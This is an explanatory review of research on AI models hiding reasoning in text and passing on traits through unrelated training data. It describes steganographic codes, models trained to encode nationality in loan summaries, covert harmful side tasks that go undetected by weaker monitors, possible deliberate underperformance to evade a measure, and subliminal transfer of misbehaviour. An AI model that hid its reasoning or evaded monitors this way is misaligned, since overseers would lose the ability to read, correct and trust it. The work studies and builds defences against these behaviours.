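A model that reasons before it answers writes notes to itself, so it is both sender and receiver. Anwar and colleagues had the receiver and the sentinel answer each question immediately, once with the notes and once without. Current models are not very good at steganography, so the researchers had to create the hidden content themselves.

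The first test used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, and school maths problems. The receiver read its own notes in plain English. The sentinel, a second copy of the model, read them with some of the words in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. With no words enciphered, the gap was close to zero. With half of them enciphered, the receiver gained 59 points from the notes and the sentinel gained 35. With 90% enciphered, the sentinel gained nothing, and the normalised gap was 1.

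For the coin-flip task, the researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The first reasoned in plain words, the second used the "Sun" and "Moon" code described earlier, and the third used four code words, adding "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 0.92 |
| Two words | None | 0.70 |
| Four words | Two words | 0.29 |
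| Same model as sentinel | Same model as receiver | About 0 |

In the most mismatched pair, the receiver gained 52 points from the notes and the sentinel gained about 4. In two of the pairs, the sentinel lacked two code words, but the gap was 0.70 in one pair and 0.29 in the other. Counting unknown words would therefore have been a poor way to estimate how much a sentinel could understand.

These sentinels answered without time to think. Giving them the extra thinking time that had helped ordinary Qwen2.5 models work out the two-word code shrank the gap. Training a separate model to rewrite the notes shrank it more. The researchers rewarded this rewriter for closing the gap and penalised it when its rewriting made the receiver's answers worse. It learned to replace the four code words with "Heads" and "Tails". The sentinel's gain rose from about 4 points to 48, the receiver's stayed at 51,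 and the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A rewriter trained without the reward for closing the gap left it at 0.91.

The experiment with GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret. The fine-tuned model wrote programs with a hidden fault triggered by one secret input, and it wrote its plans for them in cipher. The sentinels had to find the secret input from the plan. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the receiver gained 87 points from the plan, while ordinary GPT-4.1 gained 78 and GPT-5 gained 30. The normalised gap was 0.10 for ordinary GPT-4.1, which is from the receiver's own model family, and 0.65 for GPT-5.

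Similarity between models in the same family may explain part of that difference, but GPT-5 often returned an empty reply when it saw the cipher, and refusals get the same score as failures to decode. The cipher also left digits unchanged, so sentinels may have pieced together some secrets from the visible numbers, even though the researchers excluded plans that contained the secret in full.

The same experiment shows how the normalised gap can mislead. With 6,000 examples, the receiver gained only 24 points from its own plans, and GPT-5 gained none. The normalised gap for GPT-5 rose from 0.65 to 1, while the gap in points fell from 56 to 24 because the receiver had become worse at using its plans.

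The choice of task matters as much as the choice of sentinel. In another test with ROT13, the researchers enciphered every word but left the numbers alone. On hard exam questions, the sentinel could still use the notes to find the answer almost as well as the receiver, with a gap of under 3 points. Half of the notes also contained a planted remark that the model was being evaluated. The receiver, reading plain text, could tell whether a note contained the remark 87% of the time, while the sentinel did no better than chance.

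### A cue that anyone can read

A model can produce no gap and still pass on information in a way its overseer would object to. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise loan applications and then approve or reject them from the summaries alone. The training data accepted every Welsh applicant and rejected every English one. Comparing income with expenses would have given the right decision only 70% of the time. The researchers rewarded the model for writing warmly about Welsh applicants and coldly about English ones without mentioning nationality, and it reached about 90% accuracy.

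The untrained base model, acting as sentinel, predicted the decisions from the summaries as well as the trained model did, at 88%. It did worse than the trained model without the summaries, so it gained about twice as much from them, and the gap was negative. Neither model could name the applicant's nationality from the summary. The tone was a cue both models could read, and by this measure the summaries contained no hidden message.

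That result is correct under the definition, but it doesn't make the summaries acceptable. A bank would want to know if its model was turning people down for being English. A gap of zero shows only that the sentinel can use the text as well as the receiver can, so someone still has to check what they are using it for. A model may also replace public cues with private ones. Anwar and colleagues note that when Sebastian Farquhar's group ran an earlier version of the loan task for much longer, the model moved from tone to a code that the base model could not read.

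The researchers then used loan summaries to compare their measure with the rewording test. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to mark nationality in six ways. Two used formatting, two used word choice or grammar, and two used meaning, for instance by describing the same education as a strength or as a concern. Light rewording completely removed only one of the six marks. Heavy rewording weakened the four marks in formatting and wording, but it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for light rewording. Neither kind of rewording had much effect on the two marks in meaning, because rewording that preserves meaning also preserves those marks.

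The steganographic gap was positive for all six, ranging from 27 to 52 points. One 52-point gap was partly an artefact. The sentinel had learned from summaries in a different style, and it approved nearly everyone when the layout was unfamiliar. After it rewrote the summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduced the gap to about 35 points.

This comparison favours the gap in one important respect. The researchers trained the sentinel on 1,500 summaries they knew were clean because they had produced them without any code. An overseer of a real model may have no such set. The gap doesn't formally require one, but a sentinel not trained on clean examples may do badly for reasons unrelated to any code.

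### When an overseer could use the gap

An overseer can measure the gap only if they can replay the text to both agents, safely observe what the agents do with it, and see the effect before the test ends. A developer who checks how a model's reasoning affects its next answer can usually do all three. An outside customer who receives only the answer cannot, because they don't have the reasoning to replay.

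Hidden messages are harder to measure in agents that act over days with real tools. A test environment can keep their actions harmless, but it may lack something that the hidden message depends on. Anwar and colleagues prove that a message can have a gap of exactly zero in a test and a positive gap once one more piece of information is available, such as the content of a web page or the fact that nobody is testing the model. A model could also read a hidden note during the test and act on it after the test has ended.

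The overseer must also choose the right task. The researchers prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message shows no gap on any of them but shows one on a task outside the list. Such a message must be useless for every task on the list. Adding tasks can therefore reduce what a model could hide but not eliminate it, and if the list were built around specific dangers, the messages a model could still hide would mostly be useless for those dangers. The method also misses hidden content that serves no task, such as a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text, but this matters little for safety.

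A harder problem is finding a sentinel as able as the receiver. If the sentinel is less able, a gap can appear even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement that lets a competent reader guess a yes-or-no answer correctly 69% of the time. A sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 percentage points.

Using a weak sentinel can also hide a real code. On the school maths problems, the sentinel Qwen2.5-3B gained 78 points from fully readable notes, while the larger receiver gained 59, because the small model did so badly without them. When the researchers put a quarter of the words in ROT13, the gap was still slightly negative with this sentinel, but it was 5 points with a sentinel equal to the receiver.

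An equally capable sentinel carries the opposite risk. Another copy of the receiver, for example, would know the same code, so the gap would always be zero. A version from before the suspect training is a natural compromise, but if that training also made the model more capable, some of the gap may reflect the added ability. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing sentinels of different ability. A gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code. The most capable model in existence, though, has no independent sentinel of equal ability.

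A receiver might also answer badly on purpose to make its notes look useless. The researchers argue that this would be difficult because a model that ignored its notes completely would attract attention. It would have to match the sentinel's performance, and the overseer can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels. They didn't test the measure on a model that was trying to evade it.

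The overseer could instead use people as the sentinel, or a model that understands about as much as people do. A positive gap would then show that the reasoning contains useful information that people cannot get from it, but not whether the model hid that information or reasoned in a way that people cannot follow.

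## How much current models can hide in their written reasoning

Anwar and colleagues had to supply the codes in their experiments because current models are poor at hiding content. Other researchers have tested how much control models have over their written reasoning and how well monitors can follow it.

### Two skills at once

To hide its reasoning, a model has to work out intermediate results while encoding them in text about something else. To multiply 17 × 24, a model that reasons openly might write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two. To do the same inside a paragraph about gardening, it has to find 340 without writing it, choose words that encode it, keep the paragraph sensible, and recover 340 from those words when it needs the sum.

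Ordinary prose has plenty of room for hidden information. A choice between two equally natural options can carry one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report released with the model in February, gives the example of a model that chooses between a bulleted and a numbered list and later relies on that choice. Ten such choices can encode any whole number below 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The hard part is calculating and encoding at the same time, which would explain why Schulz and colleagues found that models easily learned to conceal a finished message but mostly failed at concealed calculation.

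A model can also leave reasoning out of the text and do more of it in its activations. Baherwani and colleagues found that meaningless filler alone could raise accuracy by up to 13 points. So if a model multiplies better after writing a paragraph about gardening, the paragraph may only have given it extra steps in which to compute. To show that the words carried a hidden result, a researcher has to compare them with filler of the same length, or change them and see whether the answer changes. The difference matters because an overseer might eventually decode a result hidden in the text, but not one that the model never wrote down.

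### What a failed attempt shows

A model that fails to hide its reasoning when asked may lack the skill, but it may also have misunderstood the request, needed an example, or not really tried. Training rules out some of these explanations because it gives the model many attempts with feedback, and it can also teach the model a skill it lacked. Failure after heavy training is therefore better evidence about what a model could learn than failure with a prompt, which mainly shows how the model now responds to that prompt.

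Tests of controllability can give very different results depending on the prompt. In these tests, a model answers difficult exam questions while following a simple instruction about its reasoning, such as not mentioning a certain word. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned Anthropic that the usual prompt could make models look less able to control their reasoning than they are, and supplied a better one. Anthropic used the new prompt for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that it released in June with different safeguards. At high reasoning effort, the new prompt raised Mythos 5's score more than that of any other model in the comparison.

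In AISI's own tests, Mythos 5 followed the instructions 64% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, from April, followed them 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 30% of the time. The ranking doesn't match the models' general ability, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained at that point.

These scores measure how well a model can control the wording of its reasoning, which is closer to the second skill than to the first. A model that can avoid a word can leave out a clue that a monitor needs. But the same model could follow every instruction about wording and still be unable to multiply 17 by 24 in secret. High controllability is a reason to trust the written reasoning less, but it isn't evidence that the reasoning contains a code.

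Failure after training also doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because the training may have been poor. On a test of covert side tasks, Anthropic raised Mythos 5's rate of undetected success from near zero to 9.2% with a better prompt, while fine-tuning had a weaker effect. The most convincing evidence that a model lacks the ability would be that several teams tried hard to train it and failed, using methods that had already worked on other models.

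By September 2026, Anthropic had somewhat more reason for concern. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested, both at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Is the reasoning still readable?

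If a model isn't trying to hide anything, a monitor mostly needs its reasoning to be clear and complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measures legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The researchers had a language model grade both, and checked the grader on reasoning they had deliberately damaged. Several frontier models of the time scored highly on both measures when tested on difficult benchmarks.

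The researchers present this as a measure of how readable reasoning is by default, to be used alongside tests of deliberate evasion. A high score doesn't rule out a second message hidden in the same words. The grader also stands in for a human reader, and a grader that can solve the problem itself may not detect a missing step.

Anthropic ran a related test on Mythos 5, taken from an open-source set by OpenAI researchers. Each maths or physics question has a small number of known solutions, so a model that answers correctly has presumably used one of them. A judge model checks whether that solution appears in the reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote out a known solution about as often as other recent Claude models did. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and used more jargon, so reasoning can remain complete while becoming harder to read.

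The same set includes tests that change something in the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the model. Anthropic left these out because the changes had barely affected the behaviour of its recent models. If a hint doesn't change what a model does, we learn little from the model not mentioning it.

### Weaker monitors and stronger models

Research in 2025 found that monitors could catch more hidden misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning than by reading only its output. More recent tests suggest that reading the reasoning still helps when the monitor is weaker than the model it oversees, at least while the stronger model writes its plans in plain language.

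Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a harmful side task along with its main task without looking suspicious to a monitor, the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4.6 succeeded undetected in 18% of attempts when Sonnet 4 could read its reasoning, and in 46% when Opus 4.6 could plan in private. It mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

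In the June test, Opus 4.6 monitored Mythos 5. Mythos 5 almost never completed the side task undetected when its reasoning was visible, but it did so in 14.4% of attempts when it had a private place to plan. Anthropic attributes the low rate with visible reasoning to Mythos 5 mentioning the side task in nearly every run, despite instructions not to.

Opus 4.6's rate of undetected success also fell, from 18% in the February tests to near zero in June. The stronger monitor may account for some of that drop, but other settings could also have changed between the two rounds.

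These results show that visible reasoning gives a weaker monitor useful evidence. They show much less about how well the monitor can decode hidden messages, because flagging a plan that the model has written out takes little skill. Longer thinking time helped two Qwen2.5 models work out the coin-flip code, but it is useful only if the text contains something to find.

AISI's results were more worrying when a weak monitor judged Mythos 5 by its actions. Mythos 5 completed over 60% of the harmful side tasks, and the monitor's AUROC was below 60%. AUROC is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 50%. A monitor of medium capability did substantially better but still missed some cases.

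Mythos 5 could often complete both the main task and the side task without writing any reasoning. A monitor that relies on reasoning has nothing to read in those cases, however capable it is. But AISI also found that Mythos 5's harmful actions tended to be less subtle when it skipped the reasoning. If that holds more widely, a model that evades such a monitor by writing no reasoning becomes easier to catch by monitoring its actions.

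AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic agreed that it was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but found it similar to Mythos Preview or slightly easier. Anthropic thinks the disagreement most likely comes from differences in the tasks and monitoring arrangements. AISI had warned that its tasks were simple stand-ins and that it had made only limited efforts to get the best performance from either the models or the monitors. How easy a model is to monitor depends on the task and the monitor.

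### Does greater capability make reasoning harder to monitor?

A more capable model might explain itself better, or it might need to write less. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to solve problems with checkable answers. At intervals, they tested each model's ability and how well a monitor could follow its reasoning, to see whether the two were related. Most of the monitoring tests planted hints in the questions and measured how well the monitor could detect their influence.

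Their main score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that gets each right 80% of the time scores 0.64. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

The link between capability and monitorability was weak and inconsistent. As the DeepSeek model improved, its reasoning became easier to monitor on maths problems but often harder to monitor in other subjects. For Qwen3-4B, monitorability fell with capability in maths and rose with it in code. Monitorability improved most consistently when models were trained on tasks that required following precise instructions.

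| Training data | Peak score, Qwen3-4B | Peak score, DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and science | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| The same, mixed with instruction-following | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| The same, followed by instruction-following | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain came in the first 300 training steps. After that, training on maths alone slightly reduced the score on average. A developer who measured monitorability only early in training could therefore miss a later decline.

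Monitorability also fell as logic puzzles became larger, and it was lower on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that when a problem is beyond a model, the model may rely on the hint without saying so. They also cite earlier evidence that reasoning is easier to monitor when a problem requires several steps of computation. These claims can both be true, because a model has to reveal its steps if it can solve a problem only by writing them out, but has a reason to take a shortcut if writing them out isn't enough.

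A high monitorability score may give false reassurance. More monitorable versions of the two models paid more attention to the prompt and often paid less attention to their reasoning when answering. The reasoning might then mention the hint without producing the answer. To check, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed with it. This measure mostly agreed with the monitorability score for Qwen3-4B, but for the DeepSeek model the agreement varied by subject.

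The study is poor evidence about weak overseers, because its main monitor, Qwen2.5-32B, was eight times the size of the larger of the two models it monitored. Its results count against assuming that training for ability automatically makes reasoning easier or harder to monitor. The study covered only two small models, so it can't show what happens in frontier models.

### Rewording the reasoning and retraining

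Most of these tests depend on a monitor or judge recognising something in the text. Anthropic's rewording test is meant to detect hidden content that nobody has recognised. It trains a model on a version of the text reworded to keep only the meaning. If a code in the original's word choice, punctuation or layout was helping, this model should perform worse.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic carried out the test in four steps:

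1. It took 11,000 transcripts of maths problems from the model's training, including the written reasoning.
2. It had a model based on Claude Sonnet 4 reword the reasoning.
3. It fine-tuned the Opus 4.6 base model separately on the original and the reworded versions.
4. It compared the two resulting models on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

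The two models performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information that Opus 4.6 uses in its reasoning on maths tasks. The test was expensive, so the company ran it on a version of the model that had not finished training. By then, most of the reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage where a code seemed most likely to form, was complete, and the company expects any code to develop gradually.

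This is useful evidence against a large hidden contribution to Opus 4.6's maths, since losing it should have lowered the second model's score. It is weaker evidence against a small contribution, because noise could hide a difference of about a point. It is also weak evidence about other tasks, because a model that has no use for a code in mathematics might still use one to hide reasoning its developers would object to.

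Anwar and colleagues give two further reasons why the test could miss a code. The code might survive the rewording, since codes that resist rewording already exist. Or the base model might fail to learn it from a limited number of examples, even though the original model could use it. In either case, both retrained models would do equally well, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the original reasoning contained no code.

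An earlier version of the test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rewriter, which more often copied large chunks of the text unchanged, including any hidden code in them. Anthropic reduced the copying by switching to Sonnet 4 and changing the prompt. But Sonnet 4 is less capable than Opus 4.6, and a rewriter may copy phrases it doesn't understand. So even if reasoning still works after Sonnet 4 rewords it, a person may not be able to follow it.

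A difference between the two retrained models would also be ambiguous, because the rewriter might have dropped a legitimate step or used a style that is harder for the base model to learn from. Anwar and colleagues' underlying objection is that the test measures the reasoning, the rewriting and the retraining together. A developer could narrow the possibilities by planting a known code in a similar model and checking that the test detects it. Comparing several rewriters would also help, especially if people checked whether each had kept every step.

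The system cards for Mythos 5 (June) and Mythos 5.1 (September) list no section on encoded reasoning in their contents. They do list controllability tests, but these are not a substitute for the retraining test, which looks for encoded reasoning a model may already be using. Controllability tests measure what a model can do with its reasoning when asked.

### Pressure on the reasoning itself

Penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to disguise that reasoning, as Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) showed with Qwen2.5-3B in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*.

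Anthropic tries not to put direct pressure on reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it has not always succeeded. A technical error caused the reward for Opus 4.6 to take the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Similar errors affected a small fraction of episodes for Mythos 5, which prompted the company to run several of the monitorability tests described above. Those tests can't show whether the errors made a difference, because there is no otherwise identical Mythos 5 trained without the errors.

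Models can also pick up reasoning habits from earlier models. Opus 4.6 first learned to reason from transcripts by previous Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggests training on such transcripts may be one reason its newer models don't reliably mention a side task in their reasoning.

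## Traits passed on through data that looks unrelated

Traits passed on through subliminal learning are much harder to find by reading the training data than habits a model picks up from an earlier model's reasoning transcripts. Most experiments follow the same steps as the one with wolves: a teacher with a trait writes something unrelated, a filter removes unsuitable replies, a student trains on the rest, and researchers test the student for the trait. They can give the teacher its trait through an instruction, fine-tuning, or a steering vector added to its activations. The test is often 50 differently worded questions about the student's favourite animal, and researchers compare its answers with those of the untrained model or of a student whose teacher had no trait.

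Blank and colleagues filtered the data very strictly by having Claude Haiku 4.5 reject any list with a conceivable link to cats, such as one containing 9 (for a cat's nine lives) or 99 97 116 (the computer codes for the letters c, a and t). Students trained on the remaining lists still learned to prefer cats.

### The first experiments

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. The experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Cloud's team also passed traits on through computer code and written maths reasoning. A teacher fine-tuned into broad misbehaviour passed it on through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.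 A developer who checked only the content of such data would have approved it.

The team's simplest version used no language. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes it, a small network takes images of handwritten digits and has two sets of outputs, one that names the digit and another, the ghost outputs, that has no purpose. The teacher trains only on naming digits. A student with the same random starting weights then trains to copy the teacher's ghost outputs, using only images of noise. The student learns to recognise digits even though its training includes no digit images or labels. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, repeated this with six ghost outputs and found that the student came close to the teacher's accuracy in all but the narrowest networks.

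Noise images contain no digits, so the student cannot be picking up subtle hints about digits from them. It has an advantage because it started from the same weights as the teacher.

### Why shared starting weights help

Suppose a model has weights θ and produces a list of outputs f(θ) on the training inputs. The Jacobian J is a table with one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which its row's output changes with its column's weight.

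1. Teacher and student both start at θ₀. The teacher's training moves its weights by a small step D, to θ₀ + D.
2. Because D is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JD.
3. The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At θ₀, the gradient of that error is −JᵀJD.
4. One training step of size η goes against the gradient, so it moves the student by ηJᵀJD.
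5. The inner product of this movement with the teacher's step is

D · ηJᵀJD = η‖JD‖² ≥ 0

A positive inner product means that two movements point in broadly the same direction. So, to first order, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are, and it moves towards the teacher unless JD is zero, meaning that the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student copies.

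For example, take a model with two weights whose output on a number task is w₁ + 0.2w₂. The teacher's training raised w₂ by 0.1 and did not change w₁, so its output rose by 0.02. With a learning rate of η = 1, the student's first step raises w₁ by 0.02 and w₂ by 0.004. Most of the change is in w₁, which the teacher's training did not change, but w₂ also moves in the same direction as the teacher's. If the model's preference for owls depends only on w₂ and increases with it, the student's preference for owls rises slightly.

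The result is about weights, and the student's behaviour can still change in the opposite direction from the teacher's. For example, if the liking for owls were w₂ − 0.5w₁, it would have risen by 0.1 in the teacher and fallen by 0.006 in the student. The trait cannot weaken in this way if D was itself a small gradient step that strengthened the trait, because the inner product then also measures the student's progress on the trait.

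Language models output probabilities, which adds one term, Λ. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives a first step proportional to JᵀΛJD, where D is now a steering vector and J gives the effect of such a vector on the scores the model converts into probabilities. Λ is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p holds the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of text). The inner product of JᵀΛJD with D is the variance of the entries of JD under p, which cannot be negative either.

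If the student starts from different weights, the argument fails at the second step. The student's outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait. Training pushes the student to remove all those differences at once, so the inner product can have either sign.

The argument also covers only one small step. Zhang and Chen found that students learned less once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point. They also show that a shared starting point may not be enough. In a second experiment, the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and the student copied only the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. A small fully connected network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch, passed on essentially none. In the convolutional ones, the weight changes that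 caused the confusion barely affected the digit outputs.

### What carries the trait in a language model

The derivation doesn't directly explain the wolf experiment, because that teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions, so D was zero. An explanation has to cover both how an instruction to love wolves changes the numbers the teacher writes and why training on those numbers makes the student love wolves.

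One early proposal was that traits pass through entangled tokens. A model's final layer has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so raising the probability of one token can also raise that of an unrelated one. Amir Zur and colleagues found such pairs, including "owl" and "087". Under this proposal, a teacher that loves owls would write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would come to favour owls. But when Simon Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, traits still passed to the student, as Blank and colleagues report.

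Schrodi's team proposed that a teacher passes its preference to a student through divergence tokens, the few positions in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, transfer disappeared when the student did not train on those positions. This shows where the signal is in the data, but doesn't explain how it turns into a preference.

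The signal may also be spread more widely through the data. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher model. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much training on each number would push it towards naming elephants as its favourite animal. When they left out the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, the share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Leaving out the numbers most in favour of elephants reduced it to about zero. They also sorted the numbers into ten groups by estimated effect and left out one group at a time. The results changed steadily from group to group, so the effect did not depend on a handful of numbers. Long and Paulo call this a preliminary note and do not know why the method works.

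How often a biased teacher writes each number can be enough to pass on its bias. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in such a teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia-160M models, these lists kept 40–92% of the transfer. In four OLMo-1B models they kept only 5–36%, and similar manipulations in earlier work on instruction-tuned models removed most of the effect. The order and context of the numbers evidently matter much more in some models than in others.

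A third explanation treats the teacher as a nearly random network and attributes the transfer to accidental connections that the student shares. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights, then making both the teacher and the student from that noisy model. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in the 2024 model Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama-3.1-8B, from the same year. It should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations carried the trait. The authors ran only one version of this test and acknowledge that it doesn't prove accidental connections are the main cause in the original models.

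Similar traits leave similar traces, which a purely random network would give no reason to expect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared the effects of 30 traits in each of several categories, such as colours and animals. A teacher that loved emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of evaluations, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. With 29 competitors, that would happen about 97% of the time by chance, so the teacher's trait still did far better than a random one. But gains on other traits were concentrated among related ones in all 30 conditions tested. Even if the link from trait to numbers is arbitrary, the resulting change in the student has some meaningful structure.

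### The steering-vector account

Blank and colleagues give the most detailed explanation. They argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a single vector added to the teacher's activations, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers gives it a similar vector. To calculate the teacher's vector, they averaged the difference between the teacher's activations with the trait instruction and with a neutral one. They then intervened on both models.

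When researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, students trained on the teacher's numbers gained almost none of the trait. When they dropped the instruction and added the vector, students did gain the trait. Undoing the student's learned change along one direction removed over half of the trait behaviour, and adding that direction to an untrained model made it express the trait. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and the effect was much weaker in Gemma.

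The account also predicts which traits will pass on. For 16 animals, the researchers compared how strongly the vector could make untrained Qwen name the animal with how often a trained student named it. The correlation was 0.752. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not pick up those preferences either. Steering worked for peacocks, but the student took longer to learn the preference. It had learned nothing after two passes through the data, but after ten it named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

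The correlation doesn't show that steerability causes transfer. Tang and colleagues also found a strong correlation in Pythia-160M, but it disappeared when they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. A teacher with a strong preference may produce both a more effective vector and more informative numbers.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* disagrees more directly. In its experiments on Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, students imitated a steering vector only if the teacher had been steered with one. When the teacher was given an instruction instead, training a single vector on the numbers did not pass on the trait, although ordinary LoRA training did. The researchers tried the vector at only one layer of each model, and an instruction changes activations at every layer, so a more flexible vector might have worked. The two groups also used mostly different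 models. The evidence for a single vector is good in Qwen2.5-7B, but the finding may not hold for every model.

Blank and colleagues originally concluded that transfer in language models requires an adaptive optimiser. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same step size, whereas an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. They found that training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student weakly but consistently along the steering vector, while a small share of LoRA weights have far larger gradients. Under plain gradient descent, those few weights dominated the updates and the trait did not pass on, even though the student fitted the numbers about as well as it did with an adaptive optimiser.

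Nief and colleagues have since got transfer with plain gradient descent in Qwen2.5-7B, and Tang and colleagues got it in Pythia-160M with a much higher learning rate (the overall size of each training step). Blank and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the result using Nief's settings. Adaptive optimisers make transfer easier, but they aren't strictly necessary.

These explanations overlap more than the disagreements among researchers suggest. Divergence tokens and number frequencies describe the signal in the data, accidental connections describe how that signal gets into the data, and a steering vector describes what the student learns. The explanation based on entangled tokens has the weakest support. Zhao and Zhong compared several measures with the actual pattern of transfer in 12 settings, all using Qwen2.5. The effect of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with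 transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, while two measures based on entangled tokens correlated at −0.13 to 0.44.

### When the effect disappears

LoRA's rank controls how many parameters the student can train. Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose with rank and then fell. Students named cats in 9.5% of answers before training, in 39.0% at rank 8, where the rate peaked, and in 1.4% at rank 128. Transfer required higher ranks for wolves and eagles than for cats, and it did not occur for dolphins at any rank. Training all the weights produced no transfer.

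The rise and fall may partly reflect the training settings, because Nief's group used one learning rate for every rank. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which traits passed on at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data. Tang also produced the effect by training all the weights of a smaller model. Together, these results suggest that LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but does not cause it.

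Results can also conflict for the same model. Nief's group saw almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 examples. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that Llama-3.1-8B students named the target animal almost 100% of the time after training on 30,000 examples with different settings.

Changing the system prompt can hide the trait. Nief's wolf students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in their training (Qwen's default, which begins "You are Qwen"), but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The remaining effect is hard to judge because the untrained model's rate of 8.9% was probably measured with the default prompt, and a model's favourite animal can vary with its prompt even before training.

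The students' preference depended largely on their name. The researchers switched the LoRA addition on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, and most of the effect remained for cats and eagles. When they switched it on everywhere except at that word, very little remained. Changing the prompt after training could therefore suppress the trait, but an overseer might also test a model under one prompt, find nothing, and then release it under the prompt that brings the trait back.

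Other experiments suggest that the effect is harder to avoid. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words linked to the animal. The researchers then compared students trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases with students of a teacher that had no favourite animal.

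| Teacher's favourite | Gain from unrelated sentences | Gain from sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

In the right-hand column, the teacher paraphrased insults, such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, and its students still came to prefer dolphins. A check by a third model, followed by manual inspection, found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insults in at most 0.3% of the accepted dolphin and eagle paraphrases. No person systematically checked the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning could remain.

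Gisler's group used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as did Cloud's team for its strongest and most consistent results. OpenAI does not publish the service's method. These results fit Nief's account if the service uses LoRA, which it may. Researchers outside the company cannot vary the rank or inspect the weights to find out, so the fragility in open models is weak evidence about commercial ones.

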